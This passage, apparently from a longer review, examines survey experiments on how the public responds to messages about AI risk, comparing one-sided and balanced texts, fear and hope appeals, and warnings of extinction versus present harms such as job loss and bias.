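Most of the later experiments lack the group that would be most useful here, one that reads both sides. Palm and colleagues tested a benefits article and a risks article but no article with both. Brodeur and colleagues did the same with their texts on energy, and Hou and colleagues had no packet that presented both the benefits of AI and its catastrophic risks. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), the researchers randomly assigned AI experts to read one of three warnings or a neutral article from the magazine *WIRED*. One of the warnings was by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook. None of the four groups read a case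 against the warnings.

Adding a balanced group would often have required few extra participants. The earlier calculation required 2,170 people per group because two short sentences had barely changed anyone's mind. Longer texts produce larger differences between groups, so a balanced group is easier to distinguish from the other two. In the energy experiment, the benefits text raised beliefs about AI's effect on the environment by 0.35 standard deviations and the risks text lowered them by 0.51. A balanced text with an effect halfway between these would differ from each by 0.43 standard deviations, which about 85 people per group would be enough to detect. Brodeur and colleagues had more than 2,000 participants in total.

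The same two texts moved support for environmental rules by only −0.08 and +0.11, so a text halfway between them would differ from each by about 0.095. Detecting that difference would take about 1,740 people per group. A study large enough to detect how balance affects beliefs about AI can therefore be far too small to detect how it affects support for a law.

*Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes survey experiments that the FrameWorks Institute, a nonprofit that researches how to communicate social issues, ran between July 2022 and March 2023. In one of them, 2,931 American adults read one of 12 messages or none. The messages included a hopeful vision of AI that serves the public, a criticism of companies that put profit first, and texts that combined the two.

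These texts were about biased and unregulated AI. The vision described a future in which people hold AI companies accountable, and the criticism was that nobody does so now. Both are reasons to regulate, so a message that combines them contains good and bad outcomes but is one-sided about what the government should do. The librarian's notices differ because the sentence about cancer could make a reader less willing to slow AI down.

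The combined texts were also roughly twice as long as the separate ones. If they had worked better, their length or the extra detail could be the reason. A fair test would give every group the same number of words, for instance by adding similar facts to the one-sided texts, but the balanced text would then have fewer facts on each side. Researchers who want to separate the effects of length and balance need both the original and the lengthened one-sided texts.

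### Strengths and limitations of chatbots

*Always Check Important Information!*, a 2025 study by Angelica Henestrosa and Joachim Kimmerle from Germany's Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien, compared one-sided and balanced information, but its subject was the reliability of current chatbots. In its last experiment, participants saw no information about language models, a basic definition, a list of strengths, a list of limitations, or both lists. They then read an article and judged how credible it and its author were. Some were told that AI had written the article alone, and others that a human had written it with AI's help.

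Surprisingly, describing the technology's limitations made people rate its products as more credible, as did describing its strengths. Readers may trust a source more when it admits a fault, as O'Keefe's research suggests for advertisements, or any detailed information may make a system seem more familiar. Deciding whether to believe a health article is also very different from deciding whether society should build superintelligence.

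*AI-framing (Study 9)* (2024), a preregistration that matches this experiment, contains no prediction about whether balanced information would differ in effect from one-sided information. A preregistration is a plan that researchers file before collecting data, so that they can't choose their tests after seeing the results. The planned sample was about 720 people, with at least 614 left after exclusions. That minimum gives around 120 people for each of the five kinds of information, enough to find a difference of about 0.36 standard deviations between any two. The experiment would probably miss a slight difference between balanced and one-sided messages.

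For an earlier experiment in the same series, the researchers wrote a basic description of AI text generation as a neutral comparison, but readers thought it emphasised the technology's strengths. Anyone who tests a balanced message against a "neutral" explanation of AI should therefore check whether readers find the explanation neutral. Henestrosa (2025), whose thesis *Perceptions of AI in Science Communication* brings these studies together, concludes that information about strengths or limitations hardly changes how people judge texts written by AI.

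### When arguments about extinction come with counterarguments

The experiments so far concern benefits and risks, or competing claims about AI already in use. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* is closer to the librarian's notice, which gives an argument and a counterargument. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term future of AI, published the poll in 2024 and described it as small and informal, without careful analysis or error checking.

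In four rounds, about 570 Americans estimated how likely it is that very advanced AI, if developed, will cause humanity "to go extinct or be substantially disempowered." Each person then read one of 11 texts, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and made the estimate again. Ten texts were arguments that AI threatens humanity. The other was a control about how AI might contribute a lot to music production, but the researchers introduced it as the same kind of argument.

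At first the researchers listed counterarguments under each argument. Of the 40 people who saw the counterarguments, 21 lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 left it unchanged. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur in about one in 80 polls. Many of the people who lowered their estimate also rated the argument as fairly compelling.

The researchers then removed the counterarguments. In the main round of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% left it unchanged. The average rise for the ten real arguments was about 1.3%, which seems to mean percentage points. This is very small compared with the average starting estimate of 24%. The imbalance between rises and falls is only borderline statistically significant, since chance would produce one at least as large about 6% of the time.

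Unanswered counterarguments seem to have turned a slight rise into a clear fall. The difference between the rounds is too large to be due to chance alone, even with only 40 people on one side. But people were not randomly assigned to see counterarguments. Those who saw them took part in separate, much smaller rounds, which could have differed in other ways.

Among people who saw counterarguments, 70% changed their answer, compared with 35% in the main round. The counterarguments may have given people more to think about. The form of the question could also matter, because AI Impacts used sliders, text boxes and buttons for ranges such as 5–25%, and people changed their answers much more often with a slider. A slider is hard to return to exactly the same place, but that would move answers in both directions, so it doesn't easily explain why three times as many went down as up.

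The answer format also affected the estimates people gave before they read anything. Those who answered with buttons gave much lower estimates. Two of the buttons were for less than 1% and for 1–5%, and the researchers suspect that seeing these made low answers feel more acceptable. If the answer format can change estimates this much, a shift of 1.3 points after reading an argument is hard to interpret. Across all formats, the median estimate was 11%, less than half the average, because a minority gave very high numbers.

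### Which arguments worked

The arguments that raised estimates most were about ordinary human processes getting out of control, for instance because AI gives people catastrophic tools or makes events move too fast. Arguments about AI as a rival agent, such as a second intelligent species, came next. This order agrees with the Quinnipiac poll, in which more people feared humans using AI to do harm than AI acting on its own. But if the researchers divided the 500 people about evenly, only around 45 read each argument, which is too few to rank the arguments with any confidence.

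The appeal to expert opinion did worst of all, which the researchers found interesting because people so often cite experts to justify concern about extinction. A reader of the post noticed a likely reason: participants were told that experts give human extinction a substantial probability, "e.g. 5%". Someone who had just answered 24% and believed this could reasonably lower their estimate, since the experts were less worried than they were.

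If this explanation is right, the same sentence would have the opposite effect on someone who had answered 1%. A campaigner who quotes experts' estimates therefore needs to know what the audience already believes. Surveys that offer only "high risk" or "low risk" don't provide this information, because a person who calls the risk low might mean 10% or one in a million. The poll doesn't show how people would respond to experts with much higher estimates, or to experts who give reasons without a number.

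The text about music ranked third from the bottom at raising estimates, above two of the real arguments, and third from the top in how compelling people found it. Perhaps some people meant it was a compelling argument about music. Either way, the ratings give another reason to doubt that people can report which message persuades them. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then lowered their estimate from 26% to 0%.

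### Why the two kinds of balance may work differently

A persuasive argument can leave readers less worried than before if a more persuasive counterargument follows it. Suppose a visitor to the library thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction, which is odds of 1 to 9. The argument in the librarian's notice that AI will cause extinction doubles the odds to 2 to 9, or about 18%. The engineers' reply then cuts those odds to a third, 2 to 27, which is about 7% and 3 points below where the visitor began.

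The librarian's sentence about curing cancer gives the visitor no such reason to change the 10%. It may only make a ban less attractive, because stopping AI would also mean giving up the cures.

Many people are both hopeful and worried about AI. In *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), 77% of respondents felt enthusiastic about the possible benefits of AI chatbots and 70% felt worried about the possible risks, so at least 47% must have felt both. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of nine countries, allows for such mixed views by measuring perceived benefits and perceived risks separately, with four questions on each.

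Counterarguments may also affect people who don't follow their reasoning, since some readers may doubt a claim just because it is disputed. The effect would then depend on the number of objections rather than their quality. To test this, researchers could give some people strong objections and others an equally long list of weak ones. If both lists lowered estimates by the same amount, the likely cause would be the presence of disagreement.

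AI Impacts listed objections without answering them, which makes its texts non-refutational. Going by O'Keefe's research, such messages should persuade slightly less than one-sided ones, so the direction of the result isn't surprising, but its apparent size is. A reader of the post proposed adding a reply to every counterargument, hoping this would cancel the effect of simply seeing an objection and give people a fuller understanding than removing the objections would.

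Discussion with a live speaker may have a different effect. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, report that estimates of the risk rose after a talk and two-sided conversation at Harvard. But people who choose to attend such an event differ from people who answer a paid survey, so the contrast can't show that conversation caused the difference.

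We don't yet know which kind of balance weakens a warning more, because the studies measured different things. Bingaman and colleagues asked about support for AI but not the probability of extinction, and AI Impacts did the reverse. The librarian could find out for her own notices by randomly assigning visitors to a control group or to one of four notices: risks only, benefits and risks, argument and counterargument, or argument and counterargument with a reply to the engineers. She would ask everyone how likely extinction is and whether the government should slow AI down. She would need about 390 visitors in each group, or nearly 2,000 in all, to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between any two groups.

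## Experiments with fear, hope and a mixture of the two

The librarian's risks-only notice describes a catastrophe but nothing that a government or a visitor could do about it. Researchers who study fear appeals, which are messages that try to frighten people into avoiding a danger, have long argued that leaving out the remedy makes a warning less effective. If so, adding a hopeful sentence could make a warning more effective, as long as the sentence describes a remedy.

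### From fear to action

Many health researchers explain fear appeals with the extended parallel process model, which Kim Witte published in 1992. In this model, people first judge the threat and then the remedy, as *How Can E-Cigarette Fear Appeals Improve the Perceived Threat* describes. They judge the threat by how bad the harm would be and how likely it is to affect them. They ignore the message if the threat seems trivial. If it seems serious, they become afraid and consider whether the recommended action would work (response efficacy) and whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy).

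Frightened people who believe both things try to reduce the danger, while those who don't may try to reduce the fear instead. *Appeal to fear in health care* lists three such reactions that Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach identified in 1953. People stop paying attention, turn against the person warning them, or avoid the message by forgetting it or playing down the threat.

A warning about tetanus can easily meet the model's conditions, because a vaccine works and anyone can ask for one. A warning about superintelligence meets them less easily, because the remedy might be a law or an international treaty, to which one visitor can contribute a vote or a letter to a representative. She knows she can write a letter and may think a law would work, but still doubt that her letter would make the law more likely.

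Researchers have proposed two versions of this theory. In the strong version, a fear appeal with no remedy leaves people less willing to act than if they had read nothing. In the weak version, it works less well than one with a remedy.

### What happens when a warning includes a remedy

Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, did a meta-analysis of 127 articles, with 248 samples and 27,372 participants. They compared people who got a frightening message with people who got a less frightening one or none. On average, the frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the recommended direction by d = 0.29.

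Messages that included a remedy worked better, which supports the weak version. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired, which contradicts the strong version. They also found that very frightening messages did no worse than moderately frightening ones, and their results supported none of their predictions about mentioning death.

Earlier researchers had counted a message as including a remedy if it said that the action works, that the reader can do it, or both. Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, separated the two claims in 158 comparisons with 19,736 participants, looking only at intentions and behaviour.

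| What the fear appeal told readers | Average d with this statement | Average d without it |
|---|---|---|
| The recommended action works | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| You are able to do it | 0.29 | 0.31 |

Telling readers that the recommended action works roughly doubled the effect, while telling them that they could do it made no clear difference. The second result is less certain because only one of the 84 papers varied the two claims separately, and readers probably already knew they could do many of the recommended actions, such as getting vaccinated.

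Most of the comparisons in the table are between different studies, which may have differed in other ways. Bigsby and Albarracín also found 19 comparisons in which researchers varied the remedy within a frightening message, and in those the remedy had a much larger effect (d = 0.79). But some of those studies compared a remedy that works with one that readers were told is useless or difficult. Few campaigners would write the second message, so the effect of adding a remedy to their messages would probably be smaller than 0.79.

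These averages may also be too high for AI, because four-fifths of the messages concerned health. The average effect of messages about the environment or society was only 0.06, although this comes from just 11 comparisons. A law on AI is more like a climate policy than a vaccination, because its supporters depend on millions of others supporting it too, whereas people who get vaccinated protect themselves. Tannenbaum and colleagues also found that fear appeals worked better when they asked for a single action, such as signing up for a course, than when they asked for a lasting change of habit. This is more encouraging for campaigners who ask people to write to a representative, which is also a single action.

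The evidence is also weaker for behaviour than for opinion. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear appeals affected attitudes more than intentions. Only one article measured whether people got vaccinated, and the frightening version of its message made no difference.

### Two kinds of hope

Suppose the librarian wants to add a hopeful sentence to her risks-only notice. She could write that AI could find cures for cancers that now kill millions, or that governments could prevent a catastrophe by requiring safety tests before a company releases a new AI model, as they do with medicines.

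The sentence about cures and the sentence about safety tests could both leave a visitor more hopeful, but only the one about cures describes a benefit of AI and so produces a benefit-and-risk message. The one about safety tests offers a remedy, in the sense used in fear-appeal theory. Hope for cures could reduce support for regulation, because visitors who want them soon have a reason to oppose delay. Belief that safety tests would work could increase support, since it gives visitors a reason to demand them. The progress articles in the German experiments by Silva Luna and colleagues, which seem to have made readers less afraid, offered hope about AI's benefits.

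Hope of preventing a catastrophe can also discourage action. If the librarian writes that engineers are already making good progress on the problem, much like the counterargument in the fourth notice, a visitor may reasonably conclude that the danger is smaller than she thought and that nobody needs a new law. McQueen (2018), writing about climate change, criticises the turn from fear to hope and argues that hopeful appeals have dangers their supporters haven't yet addressed.

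The librarian could test her sentence about safety tests by giving half her visitors the risks-only notice and the other half the same notice with the sentence added. If the sentence increased the notice's effect by 0.17, the gap in Bigsby and Albarracín's table, she would need about 540 visitors per notice to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. If the gain for messages about AI is smaller, as the results on environmental messages suggest, she would need many more.

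### Fear, hope and mixed articles about AI

Johanna Roniger tested messages of fear, hope and a mixture of the two on 1,200 Americans for a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, and posted the results on the Effective Altruism Forum. She wrote the dissertation over a summer and modelled several questions on 2023 polls, so her participants answered well before the warnings and incidents of 2026.

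She randomly assigned people to a control group or to one of three articles she had written. If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 300 people. All three articles explained that AI was advancing quickly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe if someone misused them or they got out of control. The fear article covered only these risks, the hope article emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed article moved from fear to hope.

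The hope in these articles was therefore that the danger could be prevented. The mixed article combined a warning with something like a remedy, so its results can't show how people would react to the librarian's notice about benefits and risks.

| Outcome | Result |
|---|---|
| Perceived risk | Highest after the fear article, then the mixed article, then the hope article |
| Support for a federal agency to regulate AI | Higher than in the control group after all three articles, with no significant difference between them |
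| Support for a six-month pause on some AI development | The fear article had the strongest effect |
| Intention to read or talk about AI risk | Higher than in the control group after the fear article and the hope article, but the effects were small |

The fear article clearly raised perceived existential risk. On a seven-point scale, 9% of its readers chose the highest rating, compared with 2% of the control group. With groups of 300, the margin of error on that difference would be about 3.6 percentage points. The share of readers who chose the lowest rating was a third of the share in the control group. Readers also found the fear article less credible, which seems to have limited its effect.

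Roniger's analysis suggests that fear was the main reason the articles differed in how much risk people perceived. The mixed article may have raised perceived risk less because its hopeful ending calmed readers. But they also learned from it that researchers were working on the problem, which is a good reason to think a catastrophe somewhat less likely, regardless of how afraid one is.

Average support for a federal agency was highest after the hope article, but the differences between the three articles were small enough to be due to chance. The study therefore doesn't establish that a hopeful appeal "creates greater support for AI regulation", although an automatic summary that the EA Forum Team posted under it says so. With groups of 300, a difference usually has to reach about 0.16 standard deviations to be significant, so the hope article's true advantage over the others could be anywhere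 from slightly negative to about 0.3 standard deviations.

According to Roniger, the average was higher because the hope article made regulation seem more effective and because readers found the article more credible. This agrees with Bigsby and Albarracín's finding that it helps to say the action works. But people who trust the government may both expect regulation to work and support it, whichever article they read.

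Fear had a clearer advantage when the question was about a pause. Support for the pause was higher among people who felt more fear after reading and lower among those who felt more hope. The pause question came with a short overview of different opinions about the idea, so the fear article had an effect even on people who had just seen opposing views.

The kind of policy may explain why fear did relatively better here. Someone who thinks the risk is moderate can easily support an agency like the one that approves medicines. A pause is more drastic, and someone who has just read that researchers are making progress may see little need for it. If so, adding a reassuring paragraph would reduce support for a pause but might not reduce support for an agency.

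People who perceive a risk don't always support a policy to address it. Roniger notes that Republicans perceived more risk than others but supported regulation less. An article that frightened them further might not have persuaded them to support a new federal agency.

Roniger asks readers to treat the results with caution. She tested many outcomes without firm hypotheses and had trouble choosing the right statistical analysis, which makes it more likely that some of her significant results are due to chance. She also used only one article for each appeal and acknowledges that the articles differed in more than their emotional tone. The result for perceived risk is the most convincing because all her measures of existential risk showed the same pattern.

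### Letters from 2050

In a later experiment on climate change, *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) also showed each participant both a hopeful and a frightening future. The participants were 1,654 American parents, and both futures were set in 2050. In the hopeful one, the public had supported strong climate policies and temperatures had stabilised. In the frightening one, the public had rejected the policies, and people lived with smog, wildfires and power cuts. As in Roniger's hope article, the hopeful message was that people could prevent the danger.

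The control group read both futures as a plain status report. A second group read them as letters from a stranger living in 2050, and a third as letters from their own child. An AI model wrote the text. The letters made parents feel more empathy for people living in 2050 but had no detectable effect on support for the climate policies. On a seven-point scale, the stranger's letters changed support by −0.01 points and the child's by −0.05, each with a margin of error of about 0.2. The letters also did not significantly change how many parents gave a 50-cent bonus to a tree-planting charity.

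Compared with the status report, the letters also made the good future seem less likely, by 0.42 points when they came from a stranger and 0.30 when they came from the child. They barely changed how likely the bad future seemed. Powdthavee and colleagues suggest that presenting several contrasting outcomes may make the good one seem harder to achieve. If this also happens with AI, mixing fear and hope in one message could make the hopeful part less convincing.

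However, the experiment can't test that suggestion, because the control group read about both futures too. Something about the letters must explain the difference. The hopeful letters, which described a hike among butterflies and nearly free solar power, may have sounded too good to be true. The gloomy letters also described in detail how fossil fuel companies had defeated the policies with misinformation, whereas the status report mostly listed outcomes, so parents who read the letters may have learned a plausible way the good future could be prevented.

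Different kinds of parents may also have stayed in each group. The researchers kept only parents who opened both futures, which left 659 in the control group, 515 in the stranger group and 480 in the child group. If the three groups started out the same size, this removed less than a fifth of the control group but more than a third of each letter group. Parents who opened a second long letter may be more pessimistic about climate change than those who opened a second short report. The researchers also hadn't planned the analysis of how likely the futures seemed.

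Testing the suggestion would require groups that read only about the good future or only about the bad one. Roniger's experiment had roughly such groups, and people who read her mixed article perceived more risk than people who read her hope article. The frightening half may have weakened the hopeful half, or people may think a danger more likely when they read more about it.

Even if the contrast makes a good future seem less likely, support for a policy may hardly change. In the climate study, parents' support for the policies was about 0.25 points higher for each additional point in their rating of how likely the good future was. If that belief caused all of the extra support, a 0.42-point fall in the rating would lower support by about 0.1 points, too little for the experiment to detect reliably.

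## Warnings of extinction compared with warnings of present harms

Some critics say extinction warnings distract people from harm that AI already does, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Another complaint, often from people who fear extinction themselves, is that the warnings don't get anyone to act. Either complaint could be right without the other. For example, an extinction warning might leave people as concerned about bias as before but persuade none of them to write to a representative.

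### Whether extinction warnings distract people

In 2023 the editors of the journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the assumption behind this advice on 10,800 people in three online experiments. All participants were American except 1,500 British people in the second experiment.

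Three groups of participants each read five news headlines, along with the opening lines of each article. One group read about existential risks, another about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits, so each set was one-sided. A control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the sets would differ in topic but not in tone.

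In the first experiment, people then rated how likely AI was to cause various harms or "be capable of causing" them. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question mixes several judgements, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. In the third, they asked all three questions. The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed the average answers.

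| What people rated | Scale | February 2024 (3,000 people) | May 2024 (3,000 people) | June 2024 (4,800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 | not asked | +0.25 |
| The same | 1–10 | not asked | not asked | +0.31 (not significant) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12 (not significant) |
| The same | 1–10 | not asked | not asked | +0.14 (not significant) |
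| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1–10 | not asked | +0.36 (not significant) | +0.07 (not significant) |
| Impact of immediate harms | 1–10 | not asked | −0.42 (borderline) | +0.11 (not significant) |

Only one of the last four rows contains a negative number, whereas most would if the headlines had distracted people. That number is the fall of 0.42 in the perceived impact of immediate harms, which narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.051) and did not recur in the larger third experiment. The difference between the two results is too large for chance alone to explain easily. Half the participants in the second experiment were British, and each participant rated only one immediate harm. Either fact could have contributed to the difference.

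The third experiment was large enough to show that concern about present harms fell little, if at all, at least in the minutes after people read the headlines. A rough calculation from the published p-values suggests that a fall of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely on any of the three ten-point ratings of immediate harm.

The article charts average ratings for people who read about immediate risks or benefits, but doesn't state how far these differed from the control group's. It therefore gives no estimate of whether good news about AI made people less concerned, or whether news about present harms made extinction seem less likely. Campaigners who hope to prevent a catastrophe by talking about jobs would want to know the answer to the second question.

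In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi says that people are much more worried about present risks than about future catastrophes. The ratings support a narrower claim, that people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely. But someone can be more worried by a 5% chance of extinction than by a near-certainty of biased hiring software. People also rated the impact of existential risks, if they came about, as roughly equal to that of immediate ones. Few of them can have meant that literally. A scale that stops at 10 leaves little room to rate extinction above other harms that seem serious.

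### What a few headlines cannot show

It is hard to tell from a questionnaire whether warnings of extinction make people stop thinking about present harms. By asking people to rate immediate harms, Hoes and Gilardi also reminded them that those harms exist. Someone who has just read a newspaper article about extinction gets no such reminder.

Ratings also don't require people to choose between harms. A person can give every harm a 9, but newspapers have limited front-page space and legislatures have limited time. Hoes and Gilardi did make people choose in the first two experiments by having them rank outcomes, but the article relies on the ratings to argue that warnings of extinction don't distract from present harms.

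The headlines were also a weak treatment. They raised people's estimate of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, and a message that barely increases one concern is unlikely to displace another. Years of extinction stories or a single vivid film might have a larger effect.

These experiments do not show how institutions respond. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, treats them as evidence that warnings of extinction do not distract individuals from present harms, but leaves open whether the warnings divert research funding and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can hide documented social and environmental harms.

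*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds little support for the complaint that warnings of extinction draw political attention away from present harms, because attention to those harms has not fallen, and has sometimes grown, while people discussed extinction. That is evidence against a strong crowding-out effect. But interest in every aspect of AI has risen since ChatGPT appeared, and attention to bias might have grown faster if nobody had mentioned extinction. This is hard to settle by experiment because researchers cannot randomly assign which legislatures hear about extinction.

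### Choosing between eighteen messages

The best-known evidence for the second complaint is *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, by Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025). They tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

The survey used maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. In each of 15 rounds, people saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. A person saw each message about three times in total. A message scores well if people often pick it as the most compelling and seldom as the least, and it scores around zero if they pick it about equally often as most and least compelling.

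Some people rate everything highly, and MaxDiff prevents this by making them choose. Picking the best and worst of four messages is also much easier than ranking 18.

Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by messages about children. All three messages about children did well, which made that theme the most consistent. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, inequality and mental health did worse, and existential risk came last. According to the paper's summary, existential risk was the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it was worst or second-worst in most groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

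More than a thousand people took part and each message appeared about 3,500 times, so the order of these 18 messages is probably not due to chance in who answered. It is more doubtful that three messages can represent a theme. One mental health message, about a chatbot therapist that made someone doubt what was real, scored so low that it pulled down the theme's average, which would otherwise have been about zero. A different writer might also have produced better messages about extinction or worse ones about jobs.

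MaxDiff scores are also relative. Suppose four notices would persuade 12, 11, 10 and 9 of every 100 readers to sign a petition, and readers could sense the differences. They would always pick the last notice as the least compelling, although it would persuade three-quarters as many people as the first. MaxDiff would rank the notices in the same order if the last one persuaded nobody.

Two of the researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, one for the communications agency Blue State and one for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. The Seismic Foundation's press release *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) describes the foundation as a nonprofit that wants to make responsible AI "a human priority", and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes its staff as marketing veterans now focused on AI safety. The researchers take the danger of extinction seriously, so they had no obvious wish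 to see warnings about it fail. But they had already argued for talking about jobs and relationships, and they say the message test validates that strategy. The paper is a preprint, and no revised version seems to have followed.

### Three explanations that nobody has tested on AI

Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons why extinction warnings might fail. First, according to terror management theory, reminders of death make people defend their existing beliefs and avoid or reject the message. Second, people underestimate exponential growth. Something that doubles every six months is 64 times as large after three years, but most people guess far too low, so a forecast of sudden progress in AI feels unrealistic to them. Third, people engage more with information they can relate to themselves, and nobody has experienced an AI takeover.

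The message test measured which messages people preferred, not why. The researchers acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence for these explanations in the case of AI.

The researchers' own results don't fit the first explanation well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction should remind people of death at least as much as messages about runaway AI do, yet they did better than messages about inequality. Messages about children came second, even though many people in the focus groups associated that theme with teenagers who had killed themselves after talking to chatbots. Tannenbaum and colleagues reviewed fear appeals on other subjects and also found no support for their predictions about mentioning death.

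The second explanation has a similar problem. A person who underestimates how fast AI will improve should also underestimate how many jobs it will take, but job loss still ranked first among people's worries. Perhaps people don't need a forecast to worry about jobs, because they have already seen colleagues lose theirs.

Lack of personal reference is a more plausible explanation, and experiments on other subjects now give it some support. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which Americans used an AI system that suggested phrases to help them write a story about how a distant policy problem would affect their own lives. One experiment, with 1,007 participants, was about waiting 14 months for a specialist after cuts to medical training, and the other, with 894, was about a cyberattack on satellites. Some participants instead read an expert's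 story on the same issue, and others wrote about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

| Effect of writing the personal story | Compared with reading an expert's story | Compared with unrelated writing |
|---|---|---|
| How close science funding cuts felt | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Support for science funding | 0.16 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| How close a satellite attack felt | 0.38 | 0.90 |
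| Support for satellite security | 0.54 | 0.67 |

The writing task made both problems feel closer by similar amounts, but support for a policy rose substantially only for satellites. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected a larger change for satellites because the subject divides people less. They also measured support differently in the two experiments, which could explain some of the gap. They randomly assigned the writing task but not the feeling of closeness, so the feeling may not have caused the change in support.

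Researchers could use the same method to ask people how a loss of control over AI would begin in their own town. A satellite failure suits such a story better, though, because participants would survive it and experience everyday effects such as a missed train or a lost phone signal.

A simpler explanation may be that people find warnings of extinction less compelling because they think extinction is unlikely. The ratings that Hoes and Gilardi collected are consistent with this, and so are the reasons people gave in 2023 for rejecting the best-known of these warnings.

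### Why some people rejected the 2023 statement

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Leading AI scientists and company heads signed it. In a survey that year by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed.

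Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports on a new sample of 1,101 Americans who gave their view of the statement and their reasons. The researchers sorted the answers of the 342 who disagreed into categories, and one answer could fall into several.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
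| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% |
| Humans will stay in control of AI | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI isn't capable of it, for instance because it has no feelings | 5.0% |
| The idea is science fiction | 2.9% |

The 36% amounts to about 123 people, or 11% of the whole sample. The statement's wording probably prompted many of their responses, since it leads readers to compare AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Several wrote that they were concerned about AI but didn't think it was in the same class as those two. Others named climate change, which the statement doesn't mention. Among the younger half of those who disagreed, 43.3% named other priorities, compared with 27.8% of the older half.

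These answers are relevant to the debate about distraction because people who rate each harm separately can be concerned about all of them. When a message says that AI deserves priority, some readers object because they think about what it would take priority over. The librarian can avoid that objection by not mentioning other dangers in her notice, but she would lose a quick way to tell visitors how serious the danger from AI is.

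Only about 30 people cited AI's benefits, and they drew different conclusions from them. Some wrote that AI was dangerous but worth having if people controlled it, which is compatible with everything in the librarian's benefits-and-risks notice. Others took the benefits as a reason to think there was little danger. A list of benefits can therefore work as an argument against the warning for some readers, although 30 people are too few to show how common that is.

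The analysis is now mainly of historical interest. One person's reason was that Siri couldn't even take down text messages reliably, and fewer people would give that reason in 2026. Rethink Priorities also warned that people may not know why they disagree, and may keep disagreeing after someone answers their stated objection. It recommended experiments comparing messages that mention extinction with messages that don't.

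### How the findings fit together

The headline experiments and the MaxDiff test addressed different questions, so their results don't conflict. Hoes and Gilardi compared the beliefs of people who had read different things, while Trippenbach and colleagues had everyone compare messages with one another. A person could pick the extinction message as the least compelling of four in every round and still come away thinking extinction more likely than before. O'Keefe's research suggests that people are poor judges of which message will persuade them, and they may be no better at judging which would make them act.

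Neither study shows what people do after a warning. In the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, few of the people who said they would sign a petition did so.

Social Change Lab, a group that studies social movements, came closer to measuring action in a British trial. In *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, it had asked for money to test such messages. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a LessWrong post by a technology founder, reports that the trial randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different AI harms in March 2026 and measured their willingness to act. On an index where environmental harms scored 100, job losses scored 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14.

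Extinction ranked last in both the American and British tests, which used different methods. This makes it less likely that three badly written messages explain the American result. The order of the other themes was less consistent. Jobs ranked first in the American test and well behind the environment in the British one, but the American test included no environmental messages.

The post doesn't explain how the index works, so a score of 14 doesn't mean that reading about extinction moved people one-seventh as much as reading about the environment. The post also reports that over a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, but it doesn't break this figure down by harm, so people who read about extinction may have signed about as often as the rest.

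### Where a campaign should begin

The argument for starting with present harms is that people already care about them. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that Google searches for "AI suicide" and "AI regulation" rose sharply after news reports about a teenager's death in August 2025, while searches for "AI extinction" had stayed low through three years of prominent warnings. The LessWrong post compares a London protest against extinction risk, which drew about 300 people, with a petition in a small Pennsylvania town that collected more than 1,800 signatures and stopped a data centre. Signing a petition takes much less effort than marching, so the comparison exaggerates the difference, but local opposition to data centres in the United States is clearly the larger movement.

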